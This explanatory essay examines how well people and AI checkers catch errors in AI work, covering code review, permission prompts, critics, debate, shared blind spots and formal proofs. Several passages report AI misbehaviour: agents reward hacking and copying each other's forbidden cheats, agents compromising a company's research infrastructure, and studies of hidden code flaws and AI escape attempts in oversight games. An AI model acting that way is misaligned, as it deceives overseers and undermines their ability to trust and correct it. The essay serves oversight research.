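Planted errors can also give a firm a false picture of its reviewers, because the AI and the reviewer may find the same things difficult. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The AI gets 1% of the easy ones wrong and 9% of the hard ones, and the reviewer misses 20% of errors in easy tasks and 80% in hard ones. If the firm plants errors evenly, it will measure a catch rate of 50%. But nine tenths of the AI's own errors are in hard tasks, so she actually catches only 26% of them. Ghanem writes the general rule as

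share of tasks with an error that escapes = (average error rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the AI and the person checking it tend to fail on the same tasks. Here, multiplying their failure rates gives 5% × 50% = 2.5% of tasks, while the true figure is 3.7%. To measure the difference, a firm would have to plant errors like those the AI really makes, and it would first need to have found enough of them.

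Feedback on real work may help as well. Between the two halves of the coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%, though their confidence hardly changed. Some or all of the improvement may have come from extra practice rather than the feedback.

Regular practice without AI is the obvious remedy for lost skill, and one of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals. Airlines already have pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. Nobody seems to have established how much practice is enough for people who review AI work, but the colonoscopy results suggest it could be a lot.

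A firm could also divide the work so that people do only the parts they are better at. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in many other ways too, so the approach is promising but still needs testing.

### Rare errors and hidden errors

Most of these experiments measure errors common enough to appear several times in an afternoon. The rare, severe errors that matter most with very good AI are much harder to study. A study the size of the coding experiment, with 216 tasks, would probably include none by chance. Researchers therefore have to plant errors, but planting enough of them to measure makes errors less rare and reviewers more alert. If only one in 1,000 items contained a planted error, showing reviewers 50 errors would take 50,000 reviews, or 5,000 hours at six minutes each.

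Severe errors may also be mostly omissions. In the medical cases Wu and colleagues studied, omissions such as failing to recommend a necessary test made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what should have been there, rather than just check each sentence for mistakes. That is harder if the AI knows more about the subject than she does.

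Almost no research measures how well people catch errors that an AI has a reason to hide. The coding study comes closest, because its defects were designed to pass the automatic checks. But the researchers chose those defects in advance, and the agent wasn't trying to protect them. In the cardiology trial, AMIE corrected its fabrications when doctors asked about them. A misaligned system might instead defend an error with a convincing explanation, or put it where reviewers seldom look. A direct test would have an AI insert harmful flaws in some pieces of work and try to hide them from human reviewers, who wouldn't know which pieces were flawed. Until researchers do this at realistic error rates, the catch rates for ordinary mistakes are best treated as an upper limit for hidden ones.

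## Are companies already checking less?

People at software companies now check a smaller share of the work. They approve much AI-written code without comment and never look at some of it, though automatic checks have replaced some of the checking they used to do. The evidence is best for software because programmers' tools record who wrote each change, who reviewed it and what the reviewer wrote.

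### Code review at one company

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by the number of changes each engineer added to its programs every month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

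By the end, about 90% of the changes carried the company's label for AI-written work, and output per developer had roughly doubled. The number of developers also grew, so the total number of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

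Because the total grew so much, these percentages hide an increase in the amount of human review. For every 100 changes before the target, there were about 310 in April 2026, divided roughly like this:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. That growth matters more for risk, because reviewing other changes doesn't catch an error in one that nobody read.

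Trust in the AI doesn't seem to explain the decline. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same developer in the same month, and people were just as likely to review the AI-written ones. They also wrote about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to finish reviewing them. Reviewers who had stopped checking because they trusted the AI would have done the opposite. (By the end, though, so few changes lacked the AI label that those may have been unusual.)

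A better explanation is that reviewers ran out of time. The company set no limit on its spending on AI tools, but each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, and the target rewarded finished changes rather than careful reviews. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers probably gave some of those silent approvals after reading carefully and finding nothing wrong, but someone with twice the load is likely to read less of each change.

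The company's software did not get noticeably worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the missing reviews would have caught few errors that anyone noticed quickly, or the AI reviewers caught those errors instead. This is weak evidence about rare, severe errors. The developers wrote 196,212 changes in 28 months, so an error that occurs once in a million changes had about an 18% chance of occurring at all.

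He and colleagues describe the company as unusually favourable to AI, so most firms have probably not gone as far.

### Open-source AI projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined the public code of a much wider group, 224 organisations that work on AI. It compared early 2024, before its methods detected any AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026.

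The share of changes reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use, and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use. The gap disappears when each contributor, rather than each change, counts equally, so a small number of prolific contributors probably account for it. The most prolific were 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end, although part of that drop came from newer projects joining the data.

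The bigger change was in how much reviewers wrote. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. The second group must also include plenty of AI-written code, since Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when it left a trace. The typical regular contributor was also submitting almost three times as much code as before. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over far more code. The typical reviewer at He and colleagues' company did much the same.

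Comments are an imperfect measure of reviewers' attention. AI-written code may have fewer of the small style faults that reviewers used to point out, in which case a careful reviewer would leave fewer comments. It would have been better to test whether reviewers caught the same kinds of planted errors in both periods, but it is too late to do that for 2024.

### Rewriting half a million lines

Some projects are too large and fast for anyone to read all the code. In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, was tired of its crashes and wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this largely with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. Just to read the original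 in that time, a person would have had to read 34 lines a minute, day and night.

In a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner says he spent about three hours discussing the work with Claude before it wrote any code. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the project also used trial runs and adversarial review. According to an unsigned summary, *Bun 1.4*, a second AI agent looked for bugs in each translated file, and the agents received the results of automatic tests so that they could correct their mistakes.

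So Sumner gave up line-by-line reading but kept other checks. A rewrite suits this approach because the old program shows what the new one should do, and a team can run both on the same input and compare the results. Rust also helps because its compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that make programs crash. A team writing a new program has no old version to compare it with, so its tests can cover only what somebody thought to write down.

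The reason for not reading everything was speed. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to do the rewrite by hand, with nothing to show users in the meantime, and he did not consider that realistic. Without AI, there would probably have been no rewrite to check. So part of the growth in unread code is new work that nobody would otherwise have done, rather than work that people used to read carefully.

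### Permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that approving so many requests leads to approval fatigue. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests.

That might be the right answer if 97% of the requests were harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses AI to judge each action blocked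 89% of the same commands.

The testers rejected six commands that the automatic check would have allowed. Requiring both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have interrupted people all day. This case is much closer to the decision rule for the software engineer than most real examples are, because Anthropic measured what the human check added.

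The experiment probably makes people look somewhat worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users mostly chose which mode to work in, and those who chose the automatic check may have differed in other ways.

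In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for individual and team subscribers. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on. Besides safety, Anthropic had a productivity motive, since business customers who used the automatic check completed about 25% more changes. For many users the new default meant more checking, because a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in a mode that skips all permission requests.

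The same users were far more demanding about plans. When Claude Code proposed a plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections may have been a matter of taste, but the users were evidently reading the plans. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a similar change as users gain experience. They let the tool work alone for longer, but they also interrupt it more often. Instead of approving each step, they monitor the work and step in when they think it will make a difference.

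### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build AI now use it for much of their own work, including work on the next models. An error in a model's development could matter more than one in ordinary software because it might affect every later model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Human review has become the constraint on the company's work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change. By August 2026, Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development as work that Claude "leads". Bodkin and colleagues point out that this category requires a person to supervise and approve the work, but not to understand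 it.

Some researchers at OpenAI have largely stopped reading code. Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another researcher wrote that they had no choice but to have one copy of a model read what another copy had produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. If that is typical, the change took months rather than years, but two people's remarks don't show how common the practice is.

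OpenAI's measurements suggest that its researchers still supervise AI agents a lot. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, twice the share in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

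An agent that fails at more than half of its tasks is far less reliable than the AI in the software example, which got 1% of updates wrong, so checking the agent's work is clearly worthwhile. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that people have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The continued human role at OpenAI therefore fits the economic argument that people will stop checking only where the AI has become reliable. If the argument is right, the differences between tasks also suggest that people will stop checking the monitoring of training runs well before they stop checking difficult code.

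Google presents itself as more cautious. In April 2026 it said that AI generated 75% of its new code and that human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported in October that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But an engineer can steer an agent without checking its code, for example by telling it to try again after a failed test.

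Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also said that the company now has to reverse a third fewer code changes (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). Pichai takes this as a sign of better code, and it may be, but the figure includes only errors that somebody noticed, as do the figures from He and colleagues' company.

All these figures come from companies with reasons to show both that their AI is productive and that people remain in charge. Bodkin and colleagues found that no leading developer publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the AI has written. The companies report how often people intervene, which is easier to count, but an engineer who doesn't understand how a program works can still intervene when it crashes.

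OpenAI, a leading company, also accepted delays for the sake of safety in July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training system and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It also tightened its restrictions and extended its monitoring. The delays came in a competitive industry, though they followed a failure the company could not ignore. Separate restrictions on its Astra model in August seem to have slowed its work less, because a rise in the computing power given to other models offset about 85% of the drop for Astra. The measures OpenAI describes did not include having people read more of the agents' work.

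### Lawyers, police and office workers

Few other professions keep such detailed records of who checked what, so outsiders learn about checking mostly from failures. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Courts have since caught many other lawyers filing invented citations.

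Under the decision rule, these lawyers should have checked every citation, because looking up a case takes a few minutes, ChatGPT was plainly worse at citing cases than a lawyer with a legal database, and a false citation can damage a career. Trust or haste is therefore a better explanation than economics for why they didn't. The police officers in Durham who usually followed a risk score from 2017 are an earlier example of people deferring to a system that was clearly not superhuman.

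Court cases can't show how often lawyers fail to check AI-generated citations, because lawyers who do check rarely make the news. But the cases show that people outside the firm can still catch the errors. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up each citation, and a judge can punish whoever filed a false one. No opposing lawyer reads a memo that stays inside an office, so invented facts in it could go unnoticed for much longer.

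Surveying office workers about how carefully they check AI work would be cheaper than observing them, but the answers would be hard to interpret. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. A worker can sincerely report checking AI work more carefully than their own and still miss most of the AI's errors.

### How well the prediction fits

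People are checking a smaller share of the work, as predicted, but the predicted reason fits less well. In the economic argument, people stop checking because AI has become better than they are. In most of these cases, they began checking less before anyone had shown that it was better, either because AI had made work so quick to produce that reviewers could not keep up or because people had grown tired of checking.

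The two causes have different remedies. A company that is short of reviewers can hire more of them or limit how many changes its agents submit. Neither step helps if reviewers catch almost nothing, as with the permission prompts. The prompts are the only case here in which a company compared people with the alternative, found the people worse and removed them from routine checks.

The first cause can also lead to the second. Suppose a company reviews less of its AI's work in 2026 because its reviewers are too busy, and by 2028 the AI makes a tenth as many errors. Restoring the reviews would cost as much as before but catch far fewer errors, so a temporary reduction could become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so.

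The claim that competition forces careful firms to follow careless ones has much less support. None of these cases shows a firm that wanted to keep its reviews but dropped them because a rival had. Competition may have prompted the order to double output at He and colleagues' company, but an ambitious executive with no rivals might have given the same order. A better test would follow similar firms in more and less competitive markets, or check whether firms that kept reviewing every change lost customers.

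Software may also be a misleading guide to the rest of the economy. Programmers can often undo a change within minutes, so reading less code is less risky for them than reading fewer loan applications would be for a bank. Records of how much companies check are poorest in fields with slow feedback, where Catalini and colleagues' model predicts the worst problems.

Even in software, it is hard to say how much checking has been lost, because other AI systems now do so much of it. At He and colleagues' company, people didn't review about 32% of changes, but an AI reviewed 84% of all changes, so it must have reviewed at least about half of the ones people skipped. Whether those changes count as checked depends on whether the reviewing AI can find the errors made by the AI that wrote them.

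## Can machines do the checking instead?

In the economic argument, people do the checking, so it stays expensive while AI gets cheaper. If another AI can do it, much of the argument fails. Suppose an AI reviewer reads each of the software company's updates for 10 cents instead of the engineer's $20, and catches 40% of the errors, as she did. Each error costs $2,000, so if we ignore false alarms, the check saves more than it costs if more than one update in 8,000 contains an error. The better AI in the example gets one in 100 wrong, so checking its updates would still be worth the money.

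*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. Most experiments use a weaker AI in place of the person, because this is cheaper and shows what happens when the judge is less capable than the AI being judged.

### AI critics

One method adds a critic, an AI that looks for faults in another AI's work. A judge reads the work and the criticism before deciding. This should help a weaker judge because a fault is often easier to confirm than to find. An engineer might never guess that a program fails when its input is an empty list, but once a critic points this out, she can confirm it in seconds by running the program. In 2024 OpenAI built a critic for ChatGPT's code, and people who used it gave better assessments than people without it 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *CriticGPT*.

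Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles. They used five pairs of models, in which the stronger model proposed answers and the weaker one judged them. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong answers equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that a critic is little use if it is no more accurate than the judge and nobody checks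 its objections.

People also do better when they have something they can check. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people used an AI assistant for fact-checking. They relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

Companies already use AI critics on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent had written by itself, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. Even with a small fraction of the computing power used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the severe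 errors in a test set. This supports the hope that checking can continue to need little computing power, although the test included only errors that people had already confirmed. In April 2026 OpenAI extended the idea to actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies certain actions in place of the user, much like Anthropic's automatic permission check.

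False alarms can make an AI reviewer cost more than it saves. In Dong (2026), *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an AI auditor from one company read short programs written by another company's model. All the programs had passed the tests the model could see, but some failed a hidden set. A single reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30%, but they also flagged 16% of the correct ones. At the eight-reading rates, the software company's AI reviewer would find three of the ten errors in 1,000 updates and flag about 158 good updates. If a second look at each flag costs $50, the company would spend about $8,070 to save $6,000, even if the AI's readings were free.

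Dong's test was hard because the visible tests had already filtered out the easy errors. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer catches more critical errors and raises fewer false alarms if it can run the code and see the rest of the project. They also tuned their reviewer to raise fewer alarms, even though it would miss more errors, because programmers stop using a tool that is often wrong. That is sensible for ordinary bugs, but the reviewer will sometimes fail to report a possible disaster because its confidence is too low.

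### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Each side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and the researchers argued that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The judge also has less to examine. A debate about a three-thousand-page contract, for example, should narrow to a few clauses that the judge can read.

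*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 507 people across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the participants started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share who chose the correct answer from two options rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be right or wrong, people did not improve.

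The gain is real but modest, since people still chose wrongly in 42% of cases and guessing would be wrong in 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Weaker AI judges mostly didn't benefit. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but reduced that of a small Google model, Gemma, from 72% to 48%. This makes debate less promising as a way to check AI work cheaply, because it worked more reliably with human judges, who are more expensive.

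Debate may be more useful while developers are training an AI. Developers often train a model by having another AI judge its answers. The model can then learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is a form of *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a good score. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's scores from the judge kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. When they trained it on the true answers, accuracy reached 77.3%.

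The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers can't always tell when accuracy begins to fall. The researchers could see it in mathematics, but a developer training a model to write business plans could not, and wouldn't know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, because otherwise the critic won almost every argument by writing at length. So the critic can exploit the judge's weaknesses too, and developers may have to find and correct each one separately.

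For now, debate is mainly a research method. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

### When the judge falls further behind

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker may fail when the judge is much weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of 11. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent whose general ability was 400 points higher:

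| Game | Estimated success of the overseer |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden traitor in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spotting a deliberately hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which people trust one model to oversee a slightly stronger one, and once they trust the stronger model, it oversees the next. Short steps are easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that more steps help where extra ability benefits overseers more than their opponents. Where opponents have the advantage from the start, a single step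 is usually best.

The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, because the models date from around 2024 and the researchers had told them to act as opponents in simplified games. The differences between the games are more informative, because they suggest that a firm can't assume a checker that works for one kind of task will work for another, and that it has to measure the gap again whenever it buys a better AI.

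A checker as capable as the AI it checks would keep the gap small, and the easiest one to get is the same model. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer, for example, are the same underlying model given different tasks. But the checker is then likely to have the same weaknesses as the AI it checks.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss the same 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Suppose instead that they share half of their blind spots. Of 1,000 errors, both reviewers are blind to 50, and each misses another 50 of the remaining 950 at random. Both miss about 53 errors, or 5.3%. Adding more reviewers with the same shared blind spots would never get this below 5%, whereas four unrelated reviewers would all miss just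 one error in 10,000.

Dong's results show that repeated readings by one model can be far from independent. Eight readings caught 30% of the defects, but they would have caught about 60% if each had an independent 10.7% chance of catching any given defect.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical apart from scale. Averaging three forecasts with that correlation is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones. For people, the paper cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 from other research, and at 0.2, three forecasts are worth about 2.1 independent ones. Some of the similarity between models is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same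 direction.

The similarity seems to grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar mistakes among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. People are likely to rely more on AI checkers as those checkers become less independent. Catalini and colleagues' model accounts for this with a penalty for correlated errors.

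An AI reviewer can still be excellent on its own. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers' comments were correct, significant and well supported more often than those of the top-rated human reviewer. But the AI reviewers' comments overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did. A journal might therefore gain a lot by replacing one of its three reviewers with an AI, but if it replaced all three, it might lose much of what the second and third reviewers added.

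A second AI reviewer often misses the same errors as the first, so it is more promising to combine an AI reviewer with a different kind of check. Dong compared an AI auditor with programs that follow fixed rules. One rule required every number in a scientific report to match its source. It caught all 49 reports that didn't match their own files, but none of the 25 whose false numbers also appeared in their files. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. On 140 faulty datasets, the fixed rules caught 92 and the AI caught 65. Together they caught 112, close to the roughly 114 expected if their misses were unrelated.

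### Cheating that spreads

Testing models separately can also miss a connection that forms later, when AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty.

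In the main setup, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. In a team of ten agents that each have a 7% chance of cheating, there is about a 52% chance that at least one cheats. If the others see it succeed, nearly all of them are likely to follow. A firm that had tested the agents one at a time would expect an occasional cheat, but could find a whole team cheating at once.

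An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but other agents could learn how to cheat from the record of its decisions, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So the spread is not inevitable, though Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than a rival. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming problems. In the networks, no agent cheated on the next problem. The study shows that agents can stop failing independently once they see each other's work, but it doesn't show that AI reviewers would corrupt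 one another, because the agents were doing the work rather than checking it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

*Formal verification* avoids many of these problems because it doesn't rely on an AI's judgement. Somebody writes a precise statement in a language such as Lean, and a person or an AI proves it in the same language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. This check doesn't depend on how capable or trustworthy the proof's author is. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

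Machine checking lets people rely on proofs that nobody could read. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. One of the kernels checked it in 28 minutes, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*.

The kernel checks only the statement it receives. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. The conjecture implies that no efficient method using only additions and multiplications can calculate a quantity called the permanent of a large table of numbers. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician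 had checked the proof. Anthropic also wrote there that Lean confirms the statements in the formal files, but not that those statements capture everything in the accompanying paper.

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows how much that difference can matter. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined, and a committee of five physicists checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee accepted the result in November, though it said of the 1,147-page written version that "we do not claim to fully understand" it. The physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI had proved a weak form of existence.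 The official description of the prize problem excludes this form unless the proof also establishes further properties. Running the kernel again can't settle the dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the Lean proof and still disagree about what the problem asked for.

In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit later complained that the committee's assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. That check is needed because the kernel can't do it, and the code and the claims can differ. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a Cambridge team found that the Lean proof OpenAI had released for another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, did not match its accompanying paper. The team's leader thought the Lean version was probably still a correct solution.

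Some statements are much easier to judge than others. The Riemann hypothesis fits on one line, and a version of it was already in Lean's public library. Saying what it means for a physical theory to exist is much harder. Most business requests are probably more like the second.

### How much work can anyone specify?

Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of prices. It might ask for a proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The company also has to require that the output contains exactly the same prices as the input. These two conditions make the specification complete, and a person can read them in less time than it would take to read the program.

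Many parts of software are like this, including encryption, file storage and the rule that a bank's debits must equal its credits. A payroll program is harder, because somebody has to translate tax law into precise conditions without changing its meaning. It may be impossible to write a complete specification for "make the app pleasant to use" or "find us a good strategy". Nobody seems to have measured what share of economic work falls into each group.

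Dong's study suggests that people leave gaps even in simple specifications. After models from three families had read the programs, 57 defects remained unflagged. For 44 of these, two AI raters agreed that the instructions did not settle what the program should do. A better reviewer can't reliably find such errors, because the hidden tests required something that the instructions did not state.

A partial specification can still be useful. The software company could ask for a proof that an update never deletes a customer's files, without specifying everything else the update should do. The proof would cover every input, including the one-in-a-million cases that are too expensive to rule out by sampling. But it holds only if its assumptions about the hardware and the rest of the system are true, and it doesn't protect against disasters nobody thought to forbid.

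This used to take too much work to be practical for most software. In 2009 a team in Australia finished verifying seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a program the size of Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years.

AI has sharply reduced the time it takes to write formal proofs in mathematics. People expected a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, but Claude completed one in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, while AI agents wrote and proved the intermediate results. This is safe because a badly stated intermediate result can't make a false theorem pass Lean's kernel. OpenAI's model took 17 hours to formalise and check its Navier–Stokes proof, according to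 The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

Software should benefit too, since Microsoft originally developed Lean to verify programs. But there are few comparable figures for commercial software, and the saving may be smaller because a company may change what it wants from a program every week, whereas the statement of Fermat's theorem is fixed. Once AI can produce the proofs with little effort, most of the remaining work will be deciding what to prove.

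### What is left for people

People still have to choose the specification, but an AI can help by drafting it and pointing out cases it doesn't cover. The company might learn from a draft that its sorting rule allows an empty list. Someone who knows what the company wants still has to read the final version. Ghanem argues that people should keep authority over the specification, because every automatic check relies on it, and should also keep responsibility for the result and the power to stop the system.

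People also have to test the checkers, which is easier with AI reviewers than with human ones. If planted errors occur once in 1,000 items, testing reviewers on 50 of them takes about 50,000 reviews. People would need 5,000 hours to do those reviews, while an AI could do them for $5,000 at 10 cents each. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A result of 1 means the checker and the AI fail independently, and a higher number means they tend to fail together. The reviewer in the earlier example, who missed 74% of the AI's own errors and 50% of the planted ones, would score about 1.5.

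The measurement can be wrong if the test material is flawed. When Dong examined the auditor's apparent false alarms in the studies of reports and datasets, some were real defects in items that were supposed to be clean. An AI reviewer might also check more carefully if it recognises the test, so a firm should compare the results with errors found later in real work.

When two checkers disagree, someone has to decide whether to release the work, and that person may understand it less well than either of them. A vote works poorly if most of the voters miss the same errors. Asking the objecting AI for something a person or a simple program can test, such as an input that makes the update fail, is better. If it can't provide that, the decision depends on how much harm a delay would do and how bad the error could be. The company can easily hold back an update for a day if the objection concerns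 lost customer files, but it can't do that for 158 good updates in every 1,000.

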